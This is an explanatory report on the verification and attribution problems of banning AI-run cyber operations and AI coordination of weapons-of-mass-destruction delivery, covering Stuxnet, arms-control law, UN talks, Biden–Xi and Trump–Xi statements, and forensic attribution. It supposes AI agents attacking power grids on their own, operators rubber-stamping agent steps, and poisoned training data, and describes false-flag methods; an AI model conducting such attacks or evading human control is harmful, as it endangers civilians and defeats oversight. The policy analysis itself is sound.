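# Banning AI-run cyber attacks and AI coordination of WMD delivery: the problems of verification and attribution

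## What exactly would be forbidden, and what would have to be proved?

Governments and researchers have proposed forbidding two uses of artificial intelligence. The first is carrying out offensive cyber operations, which are unauthorised actions through computer networks that aim to disrupt, damage or destroy computer systems or whatever those systems control. The second is coordinating the delivery of weapons of mass destruction (WMD), which include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Such a ban would be a form of arms control. States that accept it would want verification, which means collecting and judging evidence of whether the others are keeping to it. They would also want attribution, which means establishing which machine, which people and which government are responsible when someone does cause harm.

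Neither question has an answer until the ban says what it forbids, and the vocabulary is in poor shape.

### Attack, espionage and defence

The US National Academies' *Overview, Findings, and Recommendations*, the opening chapter of a book on American cyberattack policy, divides hostile actions against computers into two kinds. A cyberattack alters, degrades or destroys a system or the information in it. A "cyberexploitation", commonly called cyber espionage, takes information out and leaves the system running, ideally without the user noticing. The chapter groups both under "cyber offensive operations", so a ban on offensive operations would cover espionage under that definition, but not under a narrower one that includes only attacks. Even "cyberattack" has no settled meaning, as the National Research Council's *On the Nature of Cybersecurity* (2014) pointed out, so two governments could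 sign the same ban and commit to different things.

A practical reason to leave espionage out is that renouncing it would contradict the standard operating procedure of essentially all nations, as another chapter of the same book, the National Academies' *Alternative Futures*, observes. But the exemption creates a problem, because spying and sabotage are technically similar and the target of one may mistake it for the other, or for its prelude. An intruder who sits quietly inside a power company's network might be reading documents or preparing a blackout, and for a while the company would have trouble telling which.

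Defensive operations can also be hard to distinguish from attacks. Strengthening a system and planning for its recovery threaten nobody, but "active defence", which means disabling an attacker's ability to attack or punishing the attacker, can. The National Academies give the example of a country that has suffered an attack and probes computers in the suspected country to learn more. It sees the probing as self-protection, but the owner of the computers sees a hostile act, since the same information would help in planning an attack. *Cyber arms control*, a teaching unit from EU Non-Proliferation eLearning, argues that even a state with no offensive plans has to look for weak spots in its opponent's systems, because any counter-attack requires knowledge of them beforehand. Under a ban that depends on purpose, investigators would therefore have to prove intent, which network traffic rarely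 shows.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malicious software that became publicly known in June 2010, is the usual example of a cyber operation with physical effects. Its main target was Iran's plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spin at high speed to enrich uranium. The CCDCOE's *Stuxnet (2010)*, a case summary from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, describes software that drove centrifuges too fast or too slowly until they broke, while sending reassuring readings to the control system.

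The most commonly quoted figure for Stuxnet's damage, 1,000 centrifuges, is uncertain. It comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), which drew on the reports of international nuclear inspectors. Iran had replaced about 1,000 machines in late 2009 or early 2010, over a tenth of the peak number installed. But centrifuges of this type often broke anyway, by some officials' account at up to ten per cent a year, and Albright and his colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the equipment the software looked for. They judged Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but said that questions remained. A press account reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross, *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, also gives nearly 1,000, out of 5,000 then running, but places the loss a few weeks after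 the software's discovery, which would be the summer of 2010 rather than the previous winter.

The same press account names the United States and Israel as Stuxnet's developers. Neither had publicly acknowledged a role when The Washington Times (2013) reported on the legal debate, and the CCDCOE summary still lists the actor as unknown. The CCDCOE's *Stuxnet – Legal Considerations* says that showing who benefits is not legally enough to attribute an operation to a person or a state, though many people find the inference obvious given who wanted Iran's programme to slow down. Experts had the weapon itself to examine and could still argue about how much it broke and who could formally be held to account.

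Stuxnet may not have been the first of its kind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet* reports the security firm SentinelOne's finding that a sabotage program named fast16 is at least five years older. SentinelOne published its account only in April 2026. If its dating is right, there was no public description of the tool for about two decades, which should worry anyone who expects to count violations as they happen.

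### Weapons, carriers and coordination

Means of delivery are the missiles, rockets, aircraft and other systems that carry a weapon to its target. The best-known legal definition, in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), is narrower. The resolution requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups, and it defines means of delivery as "missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems" that can carry such a weapon and are "specially designed for such use". This excludes crewed bombers. It also excludes ordinary civilian drones, which are not designed to carry such weapons. The drafters limited the definition to that resolution, but a new treaty that used the same wording would have the same gaps.

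Delivery coordination means planning, timing and directing the means of delivery in an attack. The resolution offers little help here because it deals mostly with things that people can make, ship or seize. Its nearest category, "related materials", includes technology that someone could employ in using these weapons, but only if a multilateral treaty, an international arrangement or a national control list already covers it. The category therefore excludes planning software that none of these covers.

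Drafters would therefore have to decide for themselves where coordination begins. One example is nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders. An AI system that sorts sensor readings for a warning centre affects what leaders believe, but it directs no weapon. One that decides which missiles fly and in what order is clearly coordinating. A system that drafts several strike plans and ranks them for a general with six minutes to choose falls in between, although formally it gives advice.

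### How much the machine does by itself

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with little or no human direction. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) sorts agents into five levels by how much they leave to people. At the first level, the user directs every action. At the second, the user and agent plan and work together. At the third, the agent leads and turns to the user for expertise and preferences. At the fourth, it asks the user only for approval, when it fails or reaches a risky step. At the fifth, the user can only read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

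The categories that matter for a ban are broader. An AI system may advise a person who then acts, act while a person supervises and can refuse or interrupt, or act alone. Many governments would want to keep advisory systems, but these barely appear on the scale of Feng and colleagues, since even its lowest-level agent carries out actions on command. Human control, the requirement that people and not an AI system decide whether to use force, allows the system that advises and rules out the one that acts alone.

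Supervised action is the difficult case. Feng and colleagues list as an open problem how to prevent "meaningless approvals", where the user has stopped paying attention and agrees to everything. An officer who approves forty steps in a minute leaves forty records of human control. An inspector could learn from them only that someone pressed a button, and the treaty would presumably require more than that.

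The terms used to describe AI autonomy can mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, sets out two scales that both use the word "consultant". On one, the AI is the consultant and contributes only when a person calls on it, while on the other, the user is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative in planning and execution. A clause that permitted "consultative" AI could permit either arrangement. The compendium also reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, whereas Feng and colleagues had already placed two systems, Voyager and The AI Scientist, at their top level of autonomy in 2025. The disagreement seems to be more about the word "fully" than about the systems themselves, but a state suspected of breaking a ban could still choose whichever definition cleared it.

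### Banning possession, deployment or use

The National Academies distinguish between arms control limits on acquiring a weapon, on deploying it and on using it. Each type of limit requires a different kind of proof.

Under a ban on possession, having the capability is the violation. The precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that inspectors could visit missile bases and the sites where the parties destroyed the missiles. Finding one forbidden missile would have proved a violation. The equivalent for an AI system would be finding a model that its owner had trained or equipped to attack networks or to plan WMD strikes, together with test results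 showing that it could. But the National Academies note that expertise in cyber defence is closely related to expertise in attack, so a defender may have a legitimate use for the same model. A possession ban therefore needs a definition of the forbidden system that does not also cover defensive tools.

A ban on deployment would let states develop the capability but not put it into service. A state would break it by giving an agent in a military cyber unit standing authority to attack, or by connecting a planning model to NC3. The evidence would be orders, access permissions, network configurations and exercise records, almost all of it inside the suspected state. Older deployment limits covered things that were easier to observe. Mayhew and colleagues describe how the two superpowers checked their 1972 limit on missile defence sites purely through national technical means (a state's own satellites,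 sensors and intelligence), without on-site inspections. A satellite that can find an interceptor site cannot show which software a planning staff has installed.

Under a ban on use, the violation is an event, such as an AI agent shutting down a hospital network or an AI system timing and directing a missile attack. Investigators would need evidence of the harm, traces that connect it to an AI system, and some record of what people did and did not decide. Company logs might supply that record, but they might not exist if the operator ran an open-weight model, whose published parameters let anyone with the hardware run it without the developer seeing how it is used.

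The National Academies argue that no amount of information gathered before a conflict can guarantee that the other side will respect limits on use during it. They still see some value in promises to respect such limits, which establish norms, discourage training for the forbidden act and leave each side able to threaten a response in kind. That seems a fair defence of limits on attacks against power grids or banks. It is much weaker for WMD, because the first proof that a state had let an AI system coordinate a nuclear strike would probably come after the strike.

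According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. A ban that covered only the use of AI to coordinate nuclear delivery could hardly meet this standard. It would also need to limit possession or deployment, so that violations could be detected before the AI was used.

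Where an inquiry starts also depends on the kind of ban. Inspectors enforcing limits on possession or deployment usually know which state to inspect and look there for whatever is forbidden, while investigators of a forbidden use start from the damage and try to identify the state responsible.

### From a blackout to a response

Suppose two neighbouring countries, Norland and Estmark, have joined a treaty that forbids using AI agents for offensive cyber operations. One January evening the power fails across Norland's capital, and engineers blame ice on the lines. Nine days later a technician finds unauthorised software in the control centre, which is how Norland learns there was an intrusion. This discovery is called detection, and it depends on monitoring, the routine collection of information by instruments or people.

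UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by the UN's disarmament research institute and a London research centre, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply with an agreement. To verify a breach, Norland has to show that the intrusion, rather than ice, caused the blackout. The Natanz analysts never fully established that kind of link for Stuxnet. Norland also has to show that the intruder intended the damage, since spying can cause damage by accident. And because this treaty concerns AI agents, it has to show that an agent ran the operation rather than people.

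A judgement against a particular party also requires attribution. The trail leads to a rented server in a third country, and from there to hackers who live in Estmark. They may be a proxy, a non-state group that acts for a state or with its tolerance, or they may be patriots who have had no contact with the government. The trail may also be a false flag, evidence that a different attacker planted to make the operation look like Estmark's.

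Enforcement is the decision about how to respond. Norland could impose sanctions, break off diplomatic relations, retaliate with a cyber attack or consider military force. Military force depends on whether the blackout was an "armed attack", which under the UN Charter entitles a state to use force in self-defence. The Washington Times reported that legal experts who agreed that Stuxnet was an act of force were divided on whether it was an armed attack. Even with better evidence, Norland would still have to choose a response. UNIDIR and VERTIC state that verification cannot substitute for credible enforcement, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which surveys ways of detecting covert violations, puts enforcement outside its scope.

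A state can attribute an attack without being able to verify that the attack broke the treaty. Suppose an officer from Estmark's military intelligence defects with the signed order for the operation. Norland now knows that Estmark did it, but the order does not mention AI, and Estmark insists that a team of its own officers did the work by hand. Estmark may well have broken other rules of international law, but nobody has shown that AI ran the operation, which is what this treaty forbids.

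Suppose instead that the treaty also bans deployment, and inspectors in Estmark find an agent in service with authority to attack foreign power grids. This proves that Estmark violated the treaty, but not that it caused the blackout in Norland, with this agent or by any other means. If Norland retaliates for the blackout based on the inspection, it may punish Estmark for a third country's attack.

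Worse, the software in the control centre might show beyond doubt that an AI agent carried out the attack alone, but contain nothing about whose agent it was. Norland could then prove that a forbidden kind of act had taken place, but would not know whom to accuse. It also could not be sure that the treaty applied, because the attacker might be a state that never joined, and UNIDIR and VERTIC point out that a verification system cannot legally verify such a state's compliance.

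## What have states already agreed, and what has been proposed?

Norland, the country whose power failed, would have grounds for complaint even without a new treaty. If Estmark's government ordered the attack, it may have broken the UN Charter and would have gone against cyber norms that the UN General Assembly endorsed a decade ago, whether an AI agent or human officers carried it out. A ban on AI-run attacks would therefore overlap with much existing law. The overlap is almost complete for chemical and biological weapons, and much smaller for cyber operations and nuclear weapons.

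### Cyber operations

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids member states from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of another state. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the Charter's rules on force apply whatever the weapon. Wrecking a power station with an AI agent is therefore legally the same as bombing it, provided that a cyber operation can count as force. Most governments that have published a view accept that it can, and they judge whether it does by comparing its effects with those of a conventional attack. Stuxnet is a strong candidate under that test because it apparently broke machines. The case is weaker for a program that scrambles a bank's records or cuts the power for an evening, and governments have not agreed on the threshold.

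There are few clear rules below that line. Customary international law forbids a state to coerce another on matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its elections, but coercion is hard to prove. Some governments hold that an intrusion into foreign networks can also violate sovereignty, while the British government denies that a separate rule of sovereignty exists. No treaty bans espionage in general. The defence journal article *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* places reconnaissance and cyber espionage in a grey area and does not count them as offensive action unless they cross a threshold such as interference with critical infrastructure. In wartime, a state may lawfully attack military targets through computer networks if it respects the rules that protect civilians.

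A ban on AI-run operations would change the law most for wartime attacks on military targets, which are currently lawful, and for low-level peacetime operations, whose legal status is disputed. It would change little for serious peacetime sabotage of a civilian power grid, which is already illegal. The ban would add a second violation that is harder to prove than the first.

Governments have tried to address cyber operations that fall short of the use of force through voluntary norms. In 2015 a UN group of experts from twenty countries agreed on eleven norms, and the General Assembly then called on all members to follow them. Under several of these, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of their legal obligations, attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber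 acts. The rest mostly concern cooperation, such as helping a state whose infrastructure is under attack, reporting software vulnerabilities and protecting supply chains. Under the norm on attribution, states should consider all the relevant information after an incident, including the difficulty of establishing who was responsible.

Under the norm on territory, Norland could ask Estmark's government to stop the hackers even if they had no contact with it, and a refusal would count against that government. Norland would not have to prove that anyone in the government gave an order or that the attackers used AI.

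But the norms are not legally binding, and nobody enforces them. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* describes their implementation as uneven and accountability for violations as limited. Any collective response falls to the Security Council, whose ability to agree on one the article calls "very limited". China and Russia, two of the four states whose AI-assisted operations the article examines, can veto the Council's resolutions.

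AI entered this process only recently. In July 2025 a UN working group on the security of information technology, open to all member states, adopted its final report by consensus. The same article summarises the report's points on AI: models have lowered the barriers to malicious activity, including through AI-generated malware and deepfakes, and states should attend to the safety of AI systems and their training data. The European Union and several developing countries wanted to give AI threats priority. The United States and Israel opposed covering them in depth, arguing that the subject lay outside the mandates of the working group and its successor.

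That successor is the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum that the working group designed to take over in 2026. It has a yearly plenary session and smaller thematic groups, and it decides by consensus, so any one government can block a new commitment. It has no inspectors and no power to rule on who carried out an attack. The American and Israeli objection therefore matters, because a proposal to ban AI-run operations could fail there before anyone discussed how to verify compliance.

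The article argues that AI needs no new mandate or renegotiated norms, because existing instruments can handle it when they focus on behaviour and intent. This seems right for damage to a hospital or a power grid, since the harm is the same whether a person or an AI typed the commands. But the argument does not help with a rule meant to treat AI agents differently from human operators, a distinction that none of the eleven norms makes.

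### Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, or to engage in any military preparations to use them. Using an AI system to plan a nerve gas attack would almost certainly count as such preparation, so a member government would be breaking the law before the plan was finished. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or keep biological weapons, or equipment and means of delivery designed for them. Its central article does not mention use, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of both kinds of weapon in war, and members of the 1972 convention have since agreed that the convention also rules out use. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 covers non-state groups.

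These rules apply no matter who or what directs the weapon, so an AI clause would add very little. The biological convention, unlike the chemical one, does not ban military preparations to use the weapons, so its wording might not cover a general-purpose planning program. But such a program would be of little use to a state without biological weapons, and a state that has them is already violating the convention.

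The older rules are also easier to enforce in one respect. An inspector who finds a stock of nerve agent has found a violation and doesn't have to examine any software. To prove AI coordination, the inspector would have to find the weapon and then show what the software did with it. Drafters of an AI clause for these weapons would be wise to state that it leaves the existing bans untouched, so that no government can argue that an attack under human direction is less serious.

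Nuclear weapons are different because no rule that binds the nuclear-armed states bans their use outright. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) and commits its other members not to acquire the weapons, but it does not forbid the five to use theirs. In a 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the laws of war, but it could not decide whether use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with the survival of a state at stake. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans their use, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

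An AI rule would forbid one way of using nuclear weapons, whose use the nuclear powers still regard as lawful in some circumstances. The rule could not rely on a ban on the weapons themselves. A missile in a silo in Wyoming or Siberia does not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so an inspector who counted every warhead would not learn whether AI had a part in firing them.

### Human control at the United Nations

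Most diplomatic work on military AI has concerned autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of a Stockholm peace research institute, traces more than ten years of talks in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons. The experts there agree that humans must remain responsible for decisions about using weapons, but they have not agreed on whether a new instrument is needed or exactly which weapons it would cover.

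One of their disputes bears directly on delivery coordination. India, Japan and Singapore want the category to cover only systems that identify possible targets, select one and attack it, because they worry that a looser definition would include guided missiles. Most other states would drop identification as a separate test, since they regard it as part of selection. Both definitions could arguably miss the case that matters for nuclear weapons, because an AI system that timed a salvo of missiles at targets officers had chosen years earlier would not select any targets itself.

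The phrase with the most support is "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Bruun and colleagues report that most states endorsed it in 2025 but split on its legal status. Austria and Pakistan think the laws of war already require human control, if only implicitly. The United States regards it as useful guidance for complying with the law but denies that it is an existing legal requirement. If the United States is right, a state would not break the law merely by handing an attack entirely to an AI system, and banning this would require a new rule.

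Votes in the General Assembly give an indication of how much support such a rule might have, and which states might not support it. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi voted against, and China abstained. The United States had voted for the previous year's text. Bruun and colleagues attribute the American and Israeli shift to the change of administration in Washington, greater geopolitical tension and specific objections to the wording, among other factors. On the same day, a broader resolution on military AI passed by 167 to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea again voting against. Its main practical result was to schedule three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026.

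In a separate resolution in late 2025, the General Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to keep human control over any nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems that use AI. The United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons, voted against it. Such resolutions are recommendations, so a vote in favour would not have bound either country, though it would have made later denial more awkward. In June 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had similarly urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on nuclear use.

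Despite its vote, the United States has supported human control in principle. At a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, it was one of 60 countries, including Britain and France, that signed a statement affirming human control where AI is used in NC3. China and Russia did not sign, but China reached a separate understanding with the United States two months later.

### Washington and Beijing

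On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) describes it as the first such agreement between the two countries, after months of reported resistance. Both governments included the commitment in their published accounts of the meeting, in nearly the same words, which is about the strongest evidence available for a political statement with no treaty behind it.

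The commitment is also narrow, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. On a plain reading, the Lima statement would still allow an AI system to interpret the radar warning, recommend a response and rank the targets, then time and direct the missiles once a president had approved the strike. These tasks make up nearly all of delivery coordination, so a ban on coordination would have to go much further than Biden and Xi did.

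Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that military AI decisions should involve humans, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. If his account is right, the agreement extends beyond nuclear weapons to military operations in general. Bessent spoke to CNBC the next day and counted the agreement among the major achievements of the trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

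Bessent described the commitment inconsistently. In one version, humans must "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An AI agent's decision to disable a single enemy server would fall under the first version, but under the second only if it counted as a major operation, and cyber operations are often small, quiet and spread over months. "Involved" is also weaker than the Lima wording, under which humans make the decision, because an officer who only watches a screen while the system works could be said to be involved.

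The Chinese account is different again. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, quotes no joint commitment on military AI. Instead, it gives Xi's own statement that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report does record an agreement on an action plan for a "constructive" relationship between the two countries, so its editors were evidently willing to mention agreements.

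Bessent may still be right, since leaders often agree on things in conversation that one side chooses to leave out of its official report. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI) found no written statement released after the talks that mentioned the agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Before either state could accuse the other of breaking the Shenzhen understanding, it would have to establish what they had agreed.

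Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin the same day, and the three issued a joint declaration. This document does have a published text, but it does not mention AI. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives its four points, the last of which repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The leaders set no date for the dialogue. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin acknowledged nobody would be forced to comply, and that Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

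In the interview in which he praised the agreement, Bessent complained that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks, and The Straits Times reports that he saw America's technological lead as the best defence. His description of the agreement does not specifically address those attacks. Two months earlier, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that Trump and Xi had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI and to make good use of their dialogue mechanisms, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). One of these mechanisms is the AI safety channel described in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). "Misuse" could include an AI-run attack on a power grid, but no government has defined it that way.

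*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A written text on military AI would be a modest request for that meeting. A treaty with inspections looks much further away, because Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA.

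### Two proposals from outside government

The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (February 2025) contains the most detailed draft of a prohibition. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, wrote it with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, after three years of meetings among experts from the five recognised nuclear powers. Under the heading "Prohibition on Offensive AI Capacities", each party would promise not to build, field or use AI in NC3 for the purpose of harming, disrupting or breaking into another party's nuclear capabilities. This promise depends on intent, which is hard to prove.

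Parties would commit not to use AI to manipulate data about the readiness of nuclear forces, not to create or spread poisoned datasets (training data deliberately corrupted to make an AI system fail), and not to carry out cyberattacks on NC3 or crisis communication channels. They would also avoid AI systems that might start a pre-emptive strike by themselves on the basis of a prediction.

The commitment on cyberattacks is the most promising of the four because its wording does not mention AI. An attack on a nuclear warning system would violate it whether a person or an agent carried it out, so the victim would not have to prove that AI was involved. The commitment on pre-emptive strikes does not mention retaliation, where the pressure to automate may be greatest because leaders who believe missiles are on the way have only minutes to act. A separate principle in the framework partly fills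 this gap by requiring human operators to keep control of the initiation and execution of all nuclear decisions. It also calls for the launch command to be physically isolated from the systems that provide warning and advice.

The two organisations expect verification to be "particularly difficult" because algorithms, unlike missiles and nuclear facilities, are invisible. They concede that demanding transparency about such secret systems may be utopian, and leave it for the distant future. Until then, they suggest voluntary audits by each government of its own systems, technical meetings and, eventually, an international agency to recommend standards and run training. None of these measures would let one nuclear power check another's systems. Whether outsiders could ever confirm human control is also a hard technical question.

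As a more modest first step, the Future of Life Institute and its partner propose a joint declaration by the five powers that humans will retain responsibility for nuclear decisions. They intended it as a follow-up to the five leaders' January 2022 statement on avoiding nuclear war. In Shenzhen, three of the five repeated the message about nuclear war but did not add the commitment to human responsibility.

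The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025, urged governments to agree on limits for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people backed it, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers. The call leaves the choice of limits to governments, but its organisers offered examples. One would forbid states from delegating nuclear launch authority or critical command decisions to AI. Another would forbid the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can carry out cyber attacks and disrupt critical infrastructure.

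The nuclear example goes further than the Lima statement, since "critical command decisions" could include choosing and timing the strikes. The cyber example is narrower than a ban on AI-run attacks, because a military unit that released an agent against a foreign power grid and kept it under firm control would not clearly cross the line. About a month before the deadline, the United States and China had an unwritten understanding on military AI and a plan to keep talking, far short of an agreement with enforcement.

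| Instrument | What it forbids | Binding? | Means of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter (1945) | Threat or use of force against another state, with any weapon | Yes | No inspectorate; the Security Council can investigate disputes |
| Eleven UN cyber norms (2015) | Unlawful damage to critical infrastructure; attacks on emergency response teams; knowingly hosting attackers | No | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Developing, producing or keeping biological weapons and their means of delivery | Yes, for members | No inspectorate; members can complain to the Security Council |
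| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Developing, producing, keeping or using chemical weapons; military preparations to use them | Yes, for members | Declarations, and inspections by a permanent international organisation |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Acquisition of nuclear weapons by members other than the five recognised powers | Yes, for members | International inspectors check nuclear material in non-nuclear states; no checks on use |
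| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Possession, threat and use of nuclear weapons | Yes, for members; no nuclear-armed state has joined | International inspections of nuclear material |
| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | Leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to AI | No | None |
| UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command (2025) | Nothing; it urges states to keep human control | No | None |
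| Trump–Xi understanding (2026) | On the American account, major military operations with no human involved | No; no published text | None announced |
| Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group framework (2025) | AI in NC3 systems intended to harm other parties' nuclear capabilities; cyberattacks on NC3 | Proposal only | Voluntary national audits |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) | Examples include AI launch authority and uncontrolled release of cyber-attack agents | Proposal only | Calls for robust enforcement; governments would design it |

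## How is a cyber operation traced to a state, and where does the tracing fail?

Once Norland's technician has found the unauthorised software, her colleagues have to trace it to machines, then to people, and then perhaps to a government. They can succeed at one step and fail at the next.

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide attribution into three levels. On the technical level, analysts study code, logs and network traffic to learn how the intruders got in and what they did. On the operational level, they add information from outside the network, such as the political situation and the skills the attack required, and develop competing explanations of what kind of attacker it was. On the strategic level, senior officials and analysts judge who was responsible and why, and look for weaknesses in the case. Uncertainty tends to grow at the higher levels, because forensic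 traces often show how a program entered a network but seldom why someone sent it. Analysts can also work in the other direction, as when an intelligence agency hears of an operation before anyone has found the software.

### From traces to machines

Investigators usually start from indicators of compromise, the technical traces of an intrusion. Examples are the address of an outside computer that an infected machine keeps contacting, the digital fingerprint of a known malicious program, and a sequence of actions that a particular group has used before. With luck, investigators can then use the victim's network logs to find the machine that sent the commands.

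That machine is rarely in the attacker's office. Attackers may hijack a computer, rent one or own one, and Rid and Buchanan explain that each arrangement gives investigators different evidence. A hijacked computer leads to an owner who is unaware of the hijacking. A rented server may lead to registration details and connection logs, and a server the attackers own may reveal where they are. Attackers often reuse servers to save money and effort, so analysts can connect a new attack to older ones. But two groups can rent from the same company, and one group can take over a server that another has been using, so a shared server is only moderately good evidence that the same group was behind both attacks.

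Goel (2020), in *How Improved Attribution in Cyber Warfare Can Help De-Escalate Cyber Arms Race*, points out that internet providers hold many of the records needed at this stage, under the laws of their own countries, and overwrite them when storage runs out. A slow official request can therefore arrive after the data is gone. If the state that receives the request helped with the attack, it may hand over doctored records. Norland discovered its intrusion nine days after the blackout and would need help from Estmark, which has a strong reason to delay. Attackers can also forge the address that their traffic appears to come from.

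### From machines to people

People who write malicious software reuse code, and shared code is better evidence of a common source when few others could have had it. Duqu, a spying program, had key modules in common with Stuxnet, and because those modules were not widely available, researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both. Other code circulates so freely that finding it is almost no evidence of who was responsible. Rid and Buchanan also mention suppliers, which the security firm FireEye called "digital quartermasters", that equip several affiliated groups with the same software, so the code may identify the supplier but not the attacker. Once researchers have published a sample, a forger can also copy code from it.

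Working hours are weaker evidence. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that the group's systems went quiet overnight, at weekends and at lunchtime in Shanghai. This pattern fits a salaried workforce in China, but it also fits other countries in the same time zone, or anyone prepared to keep Shanghai hours for a while. Rid and Buchanan call such patterns "easy to fake" but report that investigators widely use them to support a case they have already begun.

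Language has the same weakness. In 2014 Kaspersky, a security company based in Moscow, exposed a spying program whose developers had named it Careto, Spanish slang for a face or mask. They had written it on machines with Spanish settings and used slang that the researchers thought a foreigner unlikely to know. Even if these clues were genuine, they would not identify a state, because people speak Spanish in some twenty countries. A forger could also have planted them just by changing a setting and learning a few slang words.

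Mistakes can be more revealing, especially when several point to the same culprit. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike, was tracking an intruder who used the name "cpyy". Registration records connected the name to a man called Chen Ping. An online photo album connected Chen to an office containing military hats, and the buildings in the pictures matched the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. An impostor would have had to plant each of these clues separately, in places that investigators might never look. Rid and Buchanan find the evidence convincing, although they report that Kaspersky and FireEye were more sceptical of research into online identities.

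### From people to a government

Hartley was lucky to find a photograph of the office. Evidence linking a hacker to a government usually has to come from sources other than the attack itself, such as intercepted calls, informants or satellite pictures. In 1998 American investigators discovered a large theft of data from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities, later known as Moonlight Maze. A military team combined the digital traces with intercepts and informants' reports, and checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. According to Rid and Buchanan, this wider search tied the theft to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

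Secret intelligence is the most valuable kind of evidence at this stage, because it can record someone giving or discussing an order. It can also be wrong, since an informant may lie and people who suspect they are being monitored can stage a conversation. A government that relies on secret intelligence usually cannot let outsiders check for either kind of deception.

The difficulty of an attack also helps identify who carried it out. Stuxnet's developers needed detailed knowledge of the plant at Natanz and probably a set of similar centrifuges to test their software on, which excluded criminals, activists and most governments. A group that lacks such resources can't fake them as it could fake a language setting, although a skilled service can hide its ability by making its work look clumsy. Difficulty therefore narrows the list of suspects but doesn't show which of the remaining ones was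 responsible.

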